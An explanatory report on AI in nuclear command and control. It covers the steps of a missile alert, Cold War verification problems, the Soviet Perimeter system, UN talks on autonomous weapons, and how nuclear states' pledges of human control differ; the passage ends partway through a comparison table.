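# Why binding international limits on AI in nuclear command have been slow to come

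## Nuclear command systems and what a binding limit would be

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. Militaries are exploring artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns its behaviour from data, for much of this work. Most nuclear-armed states have responded to concerns about this by affirming that humans will stay in control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, current to July 2026, lists such statements from seven of the nine: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and India and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty. Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

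No treaty binds any of the seven governments to its commitment. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer for an American think tank, found no legal framework that requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the decision. The seven seem to agree already on the sentence that such a treaty would contain, but that sentence doesn't specify which decisions it covers, and a nuclear launch involves many.

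### One missile alert, step by step

The United States has the fullest public record, so this section follows an alert of an attack on American territory. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a Russian system on the same vast scale, a simpler Chinese one with less old hardware to replace, and more centralised ones in India and Pakistan. The American system grew piece by piece from the 1950s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Together they must ensure that the weapons always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise, two demands that conflict.

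Detection begins with infrared satellites, which pick up the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Saltini and colleagues explain that software already generates an alert automatically if a heat signature or trajectory crosses a preset threshold. A machine-learning model could also find patterns in the sensor data that nobody wrote a rule for, and several states have explored this. But Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found no direct link yet between AI and states' efforts to become able to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before the warheads land.

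Warning crews at NORAD and STRATCOM then assess how much to trust the alert. American procedure calls for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, in practice satellites and radar, and the radars may not detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes after launch. Algorithms already merge the raw sensor data and characterise the threat. Learned models might do this faster and distinguish warheads from decoys more reliably, which would reduce false alarms, but they might also cause new ones. In 1983, a partly automated Soviet satellite system, Oko, falsely reported an American missile attack.

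If the crews are confident enough, duty officers open a conference and bring in steadily more senior people until the president joins. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president immediately, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority based partly on interviews with former officials. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) sees a benefit from AI here, because clearer warning data would leave more time for more people to talk. He also reports the fear that automated aids at this point make a miscalculation more likely. The automation that researchers can describe in public is simpler software that tracks which nuclear forces are ready, so that nobody has to phone around to ask.

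The STRATCOM commander would next brief the president on options. These come from a "black book" of strikes that planners and lawyers have prepared in advance, in a format so simple that a former military aide compared it to a Denny's breakfast menu. Planners can also build a new option during a crisis, but only a small one, because a strike with hundreds of weapons takes too long to design. A learned model could change this stage more than any other, by generating options continuously and re-ranking them as intelligence arrives. Command centres already have software that displays options and their consequences, and STRATCOM's commander told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

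The president alone decides, and may pick an option, ask for another or wait. A machine could in principle take this step too, but it is the one that public pledges of human control most plainly reserve for people. Similarly, Cold War planners in Washington and Moscow generally thought automated command was viable only if an attack had left the leaders unable to act, as Saltini (2023) recounts in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*.

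The president authenticates the order by reading out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code only proves who is speaking and does not unlock any weapon. A learned model has little to add to this check, since the code either matches or does not. AI matters more here as a threat, and Cortino and Murphy list AI-enabled deception among the things the whole system must withstand.

Transmission takes about a minute. The command center turns the order into an encrypted message of roughly 150 characters and sends it by satellite, radio and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines. Pre-programmed software already composes these messages once a human has decided. AI could route them around jamming, and Hays notes that the design of the next American strategic communications satellites allows for machine learning. Saltini found a more sensitive use in Russian expert writing,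 a potential role for AI in sending launch orders semi-automatically.

At launch, crews check the message against codes from a safe. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 silo missiles, and two crews can fire them by turning their keys. Nobody can recall a missile once it has launched. Computers have helped with targeting and guidance since the Cold War, and the AI that strategists now discuss for this step would mostly improve accuracy and target recognition.

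The public record describes many plans but few systems that anyone can confirm are in service. When Saltini surveyed the five nuclear-weapon states, she found interest in AI for early warning, surveillance, decision support, targeting and communications in all of them, although the evidence for Russia came only from experts, not official sources. In 2025, Saltini and colleagues judged it highly likely that the United States had begun to integrate advanced models. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weak support because the agreements cover research and model testing at laboratories, not use in command systems. STRATCOM's own statements are better evidence, but they show only that it intends to integrate AI.

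### The minutes available

Short warning times explain much of the appeal of automation in nuclear command. A missile launched from the other side of the world would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine much closer in about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. American silo missiles can launch about two minutes after their crews receive the order. If the president wants to launch them before the warheads land, detection, assessment, conference and decision can together take at most 28 minutes in the first case and 13 in the second. Knight-Boyle reports an expert estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time to decide. The president may have to do so before radar has confirmed the satellite warning.

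American submarines take longer to fire, about 15 minutes after the order according to Knight-Boyle and 12 according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The delay is less important because submarines at sea can survive an attack on the homeland and fire afterwards. The pressure to launch quickly comes from the silos, whose positions an enemy knows. A president could also wait until after the attack to respond, and Washington is deliberately ambiguous about which it would do.

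Neighbouring countries have far less time to assess an incoming missile. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

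### Fixed rules, learned models and the human's place

Much of the long-standing automation in this chain follows fixed rules. An engineer sets a threshold, and the software raises an alert when a reading crosses it. Such systems work well only when inputs are predictable, but when one fails, somebody can usually find the rule that failed. A deep-learning model instead learns its behaviour from training data, through many layers of artificial neurons, and even its makers struggle to trace why it gave a particular answer. In the nuclear field, Saltini adds, there have been so few crises that developers would have to train models on invented ones. Models have improved greatly since she wrote in 2023, but real nuclear crises are still too rare to supply much training data.

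Writers often use "AI" for both older automation and modern models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI together as having been integral to nuclear operations for decades, and uses "novel" AI to refer to modern models. A treaty that banned "AI" in the broad sense would prohibit warning software that has run since the Cold War.

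Command systems can also have a human either in the loop or on the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, if software prepared a launch order and sent it after three minutes unless an officer cancelled, that officer would be on the loop. If the officer were dead, confused or cut off and did not respond, the software would send the order, whereas a system that required the officer's approval would not.

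A single nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system can automate some steps and require human approval for others. The American system issues its first alert automatically, but launching a missile requires the president's order. A state's promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means little unless it specifies which step the promise covers.

### What makes a limit binding

A binding limit is an obligation under international law, usually created by a treaty. Governments negotiate and sign a text, and each then ratifies it, giving formal consent through its own constitutional procedure. In the United States, this requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The treaty enters into force when enough states, or particular states named in the text, have ratified it. From then on, a state that has ratified the treaty violates international law if it breaks the limit.

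A treaty can be binding without verification, the means by which one party checks that another complies. Arms treaties often provide for inspections or exchanges of data, but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention binds its parties without an inspection system. A binding treaty can also allow parties to withdraw. The NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and North Korea invoked that clause in 2003. Leaving a treaty is still slower and more public than dropping a policy.

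The other forms of commitment ask less of a state. The survey by the Arms Control Association supplies the examples below.

| Form | Legal force | Way out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Binds every state that ratifies it | Formal notice on the treaty's terms | None for AI in NC3 |
| UN General Assembly resolution | Recommends; creates no duty even for states that vote in favour | No formal step | Resolution 79/239 on military AI |
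| Joint statement | Political only | Either government can drop it | The American and Chinese presidents, November 2024 |
| National policy | Guides one state's own officials | The government rewrites it | US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 |
| National statute | Domestic law | The legislature amends it | US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 |

The statute looks the firmest of the lower four. In it, Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. An American court or committee might rely on that declaration, but no foreign government can hold the United States to it.

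### A narrow limit and a wide one

Even a treaty could restrict very little or a great deal. A narrow limit would require a human to make the decision to launch, but would not restrict the software that warns and advises that person. The American and Chinese presidents' 2024 statement has roughly this scope, since it concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A wide limit would also restrict AI in warning and advice. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover much of the chain, from satellite data to the list of options, but it is unclear how much the three governments meant to include. Su and colleagues point out that states have not specified which actions must stay under human control.

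A wide limit could still allow some uses of AI. Saltini proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states suspend the integration of only high-risk models, which a scoring system would identify. A model that picks the best path for a message would score low, while an opaque model that informs strategic decisions would score high.

The argument for a broad limit is that a president with under ten minutes to decide gets most of his information from the system. He may approve every launch and still be following a machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Saltini's project found mixed evidence of this in crisis exercises with experts from the five states. Younger participants in particular tended to trust AI outputs, but many participants used traditional systems instead. A handful of exercises cannot establish how a real leader would behave.

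However, better software might prevent a false alarm or give the president a few more minutes, in which case a wide limit would give up some safety along with the risk. A wide limit would also require states to give up more, because it would cover early warning and decision support, where all five nuclear-weapon states see uses for AI. The narrow limit forbids something that seven governments have already disowned in varying terms.

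## Why Cold War treaties left command systems secret

Limits on AI in nuclear command, whether narrow or wide, have little precedent. Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear arms for four decades, from the start of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 to the New START treaty in 2010. Their treaties limited missiles, submarines, bombers and eventually warheads, but never the software or procedures by which either side would decide to fire. Each government could count the other's weapons without learning much else about them, but had no comparable way to check a command system.

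### What a satellite could count

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing numbers, with inspectors on each other's territory to check. Moscow refused the inspectors. American officials privately didn't want them either, because Soviet inspectors might learn too much about American warheads. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares this failure with the success of SALT I, a 1972 agreement of similar scope. The main change in between was the spy satellite, which could reliably photograph silos and missile submarines but not the missiles inside. The negotiators therefore limited launchers instead of missiles.

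The *SALT I* (1972) interim agreement relied on "national technical means", meaning satellites and other remote intelligence, for verification. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring and not to deliberately hide its own weapons. A State Department account reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into how to verify a deal without access to the other side's territory. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never in force, also set its limits in physical terms. Under the text in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, neither side could enlarge a silo's volume by more than 32 percent.

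Command posts came up once, by accident, after the United States noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at several Soviet launch sites in 1973. New missile silos would have broken the SALT I agreement, but the Soviet Union replied that these were hardened launch-control posts. According to a State Department report printed in a 1979 U.S. Senate hearing, the United States came to agree and closed the matter in early 1977. No limit applied to the silos once the United States accepted that they housed part of the command system.

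The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came closest to being an exception. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This rule restricted part of a command system, but that part was a building the size of a stadium, which satellites could see. In 1983, American satellites found a Soviet radar in a location the treaty prohibited.

Later treaties added inspectors. Under New START, which lapsed in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but covers hid the warheads' design. Even without a treaty, outsiders can count a good deal. Analysts writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) used commercial satellite images to judge that Russia's missile and bomber upgrades were running well behind schedule, but nobody can make a similar estimate of Russian command software.

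### Why states hide nuclear command

A state risks more by revealing its command system than by revealing how many missiles it has, a number that is of little use to an enemy on its own. All the missiles depend on the same few people, bunkers and radio links, and an attacker who knew where to find these might cut the leaders off before they could order a reply.

Soviet officials took this danger seriously. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes an interview with Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Communist Party's defence department. He argued that the American Pershing II missiles in Europe could only have been aimed at the leadership in Moscow, since they couldn't reach most Soviet missiles. His department kept somebody on duty every night in the early 1980s. Two decades earlier, a top secret American paper cited by Coe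 and Vaynman had already concluded that Moscow objected to inspectors mainly on military grounds, because they might bring back information about new targets.

Details of sensors and communication links must also be kept secret. An enemy that knew the threshold at which warning software raises an alert could try to stay below it, or cross it on purpose to create confusion. If it knew how launch messages travel and how crews authenticate them, it would know where to start hacking. The United States guards such details closely. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a prominent critic of American launch plans, wrote a study of command problems for a congressional office. The Pentagon classified it so highly that the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified documents, has been unable to find a copy.

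Uncertainty can also deter. A government thinking of killing an enemy's leaders may hold back because it can't tell whether the enemy would still launch its missiles. This is a weaker reason for secrecy than the others, since a state could announce that it is certain to retaliate and still hide how it would retaliate. The Soviet Union nevertheless didn't announce the system it built to make retaliation certain.

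### Perimeter

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Nine years later, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) explained that the first missile had carried a radio that transmitted the launch order to the second. The newspaper article was based on interviews with Russians who had designed and run the system.

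The system was Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. In Blair's account, the General Staff, the top military command, first sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station can then act by itself. Its instruments check whether contact with the General Staff has broken off and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby. If both have happened, the equipment composes a launch order and transmits it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the missiles below launch without any action by their crews.

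Accounts differ over what people do after the General Staff has switched the system on. Blair describes a small team at the station who carry out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else is automatic. The journalist Thompson (2009) gives people a larger role in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, relying heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. He writes that the system runs a series of if-then checks, then passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. A book extract by Buchanan and Imbrie in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* also leaves the decision to a junior officer there.

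Two Soviet generals gave accounts that conflict with both versions and with each other. Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues in 1992 that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the launch without anyone needing to push a button. General Andrian Danilevich said in an interview for the same project that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger too dangerous and unreliable, and had stopped work on it. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several other interviewees agreed with Korobushin that the trigger was deployed.

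Some of this disagreement may come from people describing different things. The command rockets could work with a manual trigger as well as an automatic one, so Danilevich could be right that the fully automatic version never entered service, even though the rockets did. Korobushin was well placed to know, but his interview survives only as a summary made from notes. Those who say the system was deployed agree that it stays off until somebody senior activates it in a crisis.

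Moscow's secrecy about Perimeter is surprising, because knowing about the system could have deterred an attacker. Thompson's sources gave two explanations. Moscow feared that the Americans would find a way to disable Perimeter if they knew about it. Its designers also meant it to restrain Soviet leaders, who could wait when a warning was doubtful, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. For that purpose, only Soviet leaders needed to know about the system. The evidence for this second explanation is mainly the word of two insiders, who had reason to present their work favorably.

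The United States relied mostly on people to solve the same problem. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with Washington and detected nuclear explosions on American soil. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast a launch order, but The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* points out that somebody had to decide to use them.

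Russia apparently still has Perimeter. Warrior Maven, a defence news site, quotes the retired Russian general Viktor Yesin confirming that it works and has been improved, without explaining how. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin urged officials that year to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, however modern they already were. Neither statement shows that Russia has added learned models. The system the Soviet sources describe follows fixed rules, so it isn't AI in the sense used here, although Engadget's headline calls it that.

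American intelligence watched Perimeter operate in 1984 but saw only two missiles. More than forty years later, outsiders still can't determine whether a human was in the loop, which they would need to know to verify a limit on automated launch.

### When inspection reveals too much

States often refuse to let inspectors in, and Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to explain why. In it, one state might secretly arm and another wants to stop it. For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If satellites and spies can do the monitoring, they don't reveal too much, and the states can agree on what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise they need an open deal, with inspectors or exchanges of information. No deal is possible when enough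 openness to catch cheating is also enough to endanger the inspected state.

For a closed deal, the first requirement comes down to one inequality:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period, and k is its cost. S is the two states' combined benefit from the deal, W is what the cheater would have once armed, V is what it would have after the deal collapsed, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Better detection raises the left side, so a deal can survive more temptation.

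The history fits the model fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspection of aircraft and armies partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want anyone to know.

In the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same right in America. Officials called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to inspection. Coe and Vaynman describe the solution at one Soviet factory, which had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25. The Americans installed a sensor at the gate that measured only the part of a missile where the two types differed. The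 Soviets later complained that the images were a few centimetres too large.

The closest inspectors have come to examining a leader's own command was in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question officials in the security office that hid his weapons programmes. The same office protected him from assassination, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors at the palaces and the security office. The United States took this as a sign of hidden weapons, which Iraq no longer had, and invaded in 2003.

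Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, especially hawks who rejected any treaty as too easy to cheat on. Coe and Vaynman reply that governments could have satisfied the hawks with stricter inspection if it had been safe. That is plausible for the American side, where the archives are rich, but harder to check for the Soviet side, where they are thin. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives politics a larger role, arguing that a change of leadership or social unrest can open the way to an agreement. None of these cases was about command software, but the model still applies to it. The outlook is bad because inspectors would have to examine the secret itself, whereas in most treaties the danger is that they see a secret that happens to be near the weapon.

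### Silos and software in numbers

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p. This falls to zero when p is 25 percent, so a calculating government complies with the treaty if the chance of detection is higher than that.

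A 25 percent chance of detecting an illegal silo is easy to reach without anyone entering the country. If each satellite pass over the construction site has only a one in twenty chance of detecting anything, and the chances are independent, six passes bring the total to about 26 percent. A silo takes many months to dig, so the satellite makes far more than six passes.

Now suppose the state has secretly given one of its command systems the ability to send a launch order without human approval. The satellite has almost no chance of detecting this, so inspectors have to go inside. The American network has about 250 systems. If one of them has the forbidden feature and inspectors choose systems at random, they must examine 63 to have more than a 25 percent chance of finding it, assuming they recognise it whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, they must examine 126, more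 than half the network.

The inspecting state also learns something about how to attack from each system it examines. If the treaty is worth 5 to that state and each system examined gives it a military advantage worth 0.1, then after more than 50 systems it gains more by using what it has learned than by keeping the treaty. If deterring cheating requires examining 63 systems, no number of inspections is both safe and enough to deter cheating.

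Fewer inspections are needed when cheating is less tempting. If a secret automatic launcher were worth only 2 to its owner, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall to a little over 6 percent, and 16 inspections would be enough. A government that sees no military use for automated launch should therefore find a ban easier to accept. However, the calculation understates the risk of inspections by treating all the systems alike. A single inspection of the system that handles launch codes could reveal secrets worth more than the whole treaty.

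### Code that changes after the inspectors leave

The example also depends on the forbidden feature still being there when the inspectors arrive. An engineer can replace a program in minutes and restore it after the visit, whereas nobody can remove a silo overnight. The 1994 American and Russian pledge to stop aiming missiles at each other had the same weakness. Sealing the software isn't realistic, because any military has to repair faults and close security holes, and most changes to its code are legitimate.

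Learned models add a further problem because retraining can change how a model behaves without changing the program that runs it. Even with full access, an inspector would mostly find a very large table of numbers, with no written rule to check.

Nuclear command systems also overlap with conventional ones. The infrared satellites that warn the United States of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles, and software that sorts their data can serve both purposes. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a similar dilemma between civilian and military technology: states want to restrain the dangerous use without giving up the valuable one. Negotiators faced this problem in the 1920s, when the United States ruled out limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. A ban on learned models in nuclear warning would either remove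 them from conventional missile defence too or leave identical copies running there. Inspectors would have to monitor the connection between the two systems, which would require seeing more of the network.

### Showing the procedure instead of the code

Inspectors may not need to read the code. The missile-factory sensor worked because it revealed one fact and hid everything else, and a similar check could work for a launch procedure. Foreign officers could watch a drill in which the crew withholds its approval and see that no order goes out. Better still, a state could build the human step into hardware, as a physical switch that keeps the circuit broken until someone turns it. Inspectors can examine a switch much as they would a silo. To detect later changes, the two sides could record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short string that changes whenever the code does but doesn't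 reveal the code.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor who would see everything and report only whether the state was complying. Both sides would have to trust that monitor, which would be difficult after Iraq. Fingerprints can show that a program hasn't changed, but not that it was harmless to begin with.

Such methods could partly support a narrow limit, because the final decision leaves a physical trace in keys, switches and crews. They would do much less for a wide one, because a drill can't show how far a model influenced the warning that reached the president, or why one option was at the top of his list. Even for the narrow limit, a demonstration proves only that one route to launch requires a human, not that every route does. A visitor to a Russian missile base on an ordinary day would see a genuine display of officers turning keys, but would not see Perimeter operating, because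 it would be off.

States may accept evidence of compliance that falls short of proof. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrain weapons since ancient times and found that states can sometimes rely on their own intelligence gathering instead of formal inspections. They also found that a lasting agreement needs a clear line between what it permits and what it forbids. Two governments would have to agree on what human control is before they could convincingly demonstrate it.

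## Disputes over autonomy and human control since 2012

Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about what human control of a weapon means. They have mostly had in mind drones and other machines that might pick their own targets, not nuclear forces. When governments began to make promises about AI in nuclear command, they borrowed terms from that debate that had no agreed meaning.

### The Pentagon's definitions

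In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons that classified them by the human operator's role. Under the definition quoted by the Arms Control Association, a person is in the loop if the weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. The directive required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not specify what level was appropriate or ban autonomous weapons.

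These definitions suit a drone hunting for tanks better than a nuclear missile. Planners choose a silo missile's target in advance, so the missile selects nothing itself. Even the Soviet Perimeter system would have fired only at targets that people had picked. Worries about AI in nuclear command are about the decision to fire and the information behind it, which the 2012 definitions barely address.

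### The talks on autonomous weapons

In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that restricts weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate, agreed to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Informal meetings began in 2014, and a group of governmental experts took over in 2017. CCW members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

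Campaigners wanted a standard of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 put forward in 2013. The phrase was hard to oppose and about as hard to apply. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe two views of the standard in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of a Swedish peace institute's yearbook. Some states argue that the law of war already requires meaningful control, which implies that a person keeps analysing and deciding. Others reply that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. For example, an anti-missile gun on a ship in the open sea might need much less than a drone over a city.

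The experts did agree in 2019 that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. But responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, since a dog's owner, for example, may be responsible for a bite he had no chance to prevent.

By 2025 the talks centred on a draft called the "rolling text", which the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The group met for ten days that year, and delegates argued over single words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep "lethal" in the description of the weapons because it was in the group's mandate. Most states wanted to drop it because it might exempt weapons that injure people or damage property without killing anyone. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that perform all three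 functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, because a broader definition might include ordinary guided missiles. Most others, including the United Kingdom, thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it and that adding "identify" would narrow the category too much. Bruun and colleagues attribute these apparently technical disputes to states' interests in which of their weapons a future agreement would cover.

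The chair offered "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise. Most states accepted the phrase but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held that the law of war already implicitly requires such control. The United States called it useful guidance for obeying the law, not a legal requirement. India and Israel asked whether it would apply during design, deployment and use alike.

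These disputes have carried over into the nuclear debate. The Indian and Israeli question resembles the question of whether a nuclear pledge covers software that warns and advises, or only the final decision. The worry about guided missiles resembles the worry that a limit on "AI" would cover warning software that has run for decades. The disagreement over legal status also affects what a nuclear treaty would do, since it would mostly restate the law if human control is already required, but would create a new duty if human control is only guidance. The phrase itself also appears in the nuclear debate. Pakistan told the UN Secretary-General that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", a principle that some states had already adopted publicly.

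Governments have also had more practice discussing autonomous weapons than other military AI. When the Secretary-General asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied, but only 31 replied when he asked about the rest of military AI for a report published in 2025.

### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a rule on autonomous weapons was broad by then. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024) counted 36 submissions in favour of a standard of human control. In September 2025, 42 CCW members said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, but did not specify whether the result should be binding. The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, and the CCW's review conference, due in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do next.

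*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer opened by proposing fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol, the form in which the CCW makes binding rules. A group of seven countries had wanted the draft a year sooner. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, so he is not neutral. But his later article, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), follows the drafts almost hour by hour and shows how the text was weakened.

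Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. At the midpoint, the campaigners' tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, listed nearly a hundred governments in favour of a binding instrument of some kind. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Friday's draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

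At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still said the conference would "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date and reports that the states did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The conference did not decide whether the instrument will be binding, whether it will prohibit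 anything or how much human control it will require. Any of the 128 parties can block a binding text at a later meeting.

Any agreement from the CCW talks is unlikely to cover nuclear command, because the CCW deals with conventional weapons. The talks are also a discouraging precedent, since the states Løvold saw weakening the text were Russia and the United States, two of those that any nuclear limit would most need. The comparison is imperfect, however. A nuclear limit could start with two governments and wouldn't need the agreement of 128. But supporters of a rule on autonomous weapons can leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as states did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would achieve much less for nuclear command, because a treaty without nuclear-armed members would restrict no nuclear command system.

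### What five nuclear wordings cover

Nuclear-armed states have meanwhile made their pledges separately or in small groups, in different words. The Arms Control Association finds that the pledges have no agreed definitions and that the major nuclear powers are holding no active talks on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

The first of the joint texts was also the broadest. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The American and Chinese presidents' statement of November 2024 covers only the decision itself, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

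Sources differ on how India described human control of nuclear weapons when its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, addressed the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, in February 2026. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* quotes him as saying that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". Lokmat Times (2026) paraphrases him in terms closer to the first version. The difference matters because a state makes many decisions regarding nuclear weapons before it decides to use one.

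Russia's national report for the 2026 NPT conference affirms "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" and adds that the president makes any decision to use them. The newsletter *Messages from Moscow* (2026) identified no earlier Russian statement like it and called it encouraging. The phrase "in the field of nuclear weapons" is broad enough to cover the whole nuclear chain of command, but the statement doesn't specify where a human must be involved.

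In its May 2026 report, the United States promises that a human will always be in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions about starting or ending nuclear use. The report omits the 2022 paper's phrase "all actions critical to", which was the clearest sign that every important step needs a human, although the new wording sounds firmer. The Arms Control Association treats the promise as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and Washington probably intended no change.

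The table compares what each wording would forbid if a machine carried out one function entirely by itself, with nobody approving the result before the next step begins. The functions are merging data from satellites and radars (sensor fusion), judging whether an attack is real, ranking strike options for the president, passing on a launch order, and retaliating if the leaders are dead. The table gives each wording its ordinary meaning and uses the Arms Control Association's version for India. "Forbids" means that the pledge rules the practice out, not that the law does.

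| Function left to a machine | French, British and US paper, 2022 | US–China sentence, 2024 | Indian statement, 2026 | Russian report, 2026 | US report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Unclear | Allows | Allows | Unclear | Unclear |
| Attack assessment | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Unclear | Unclear |
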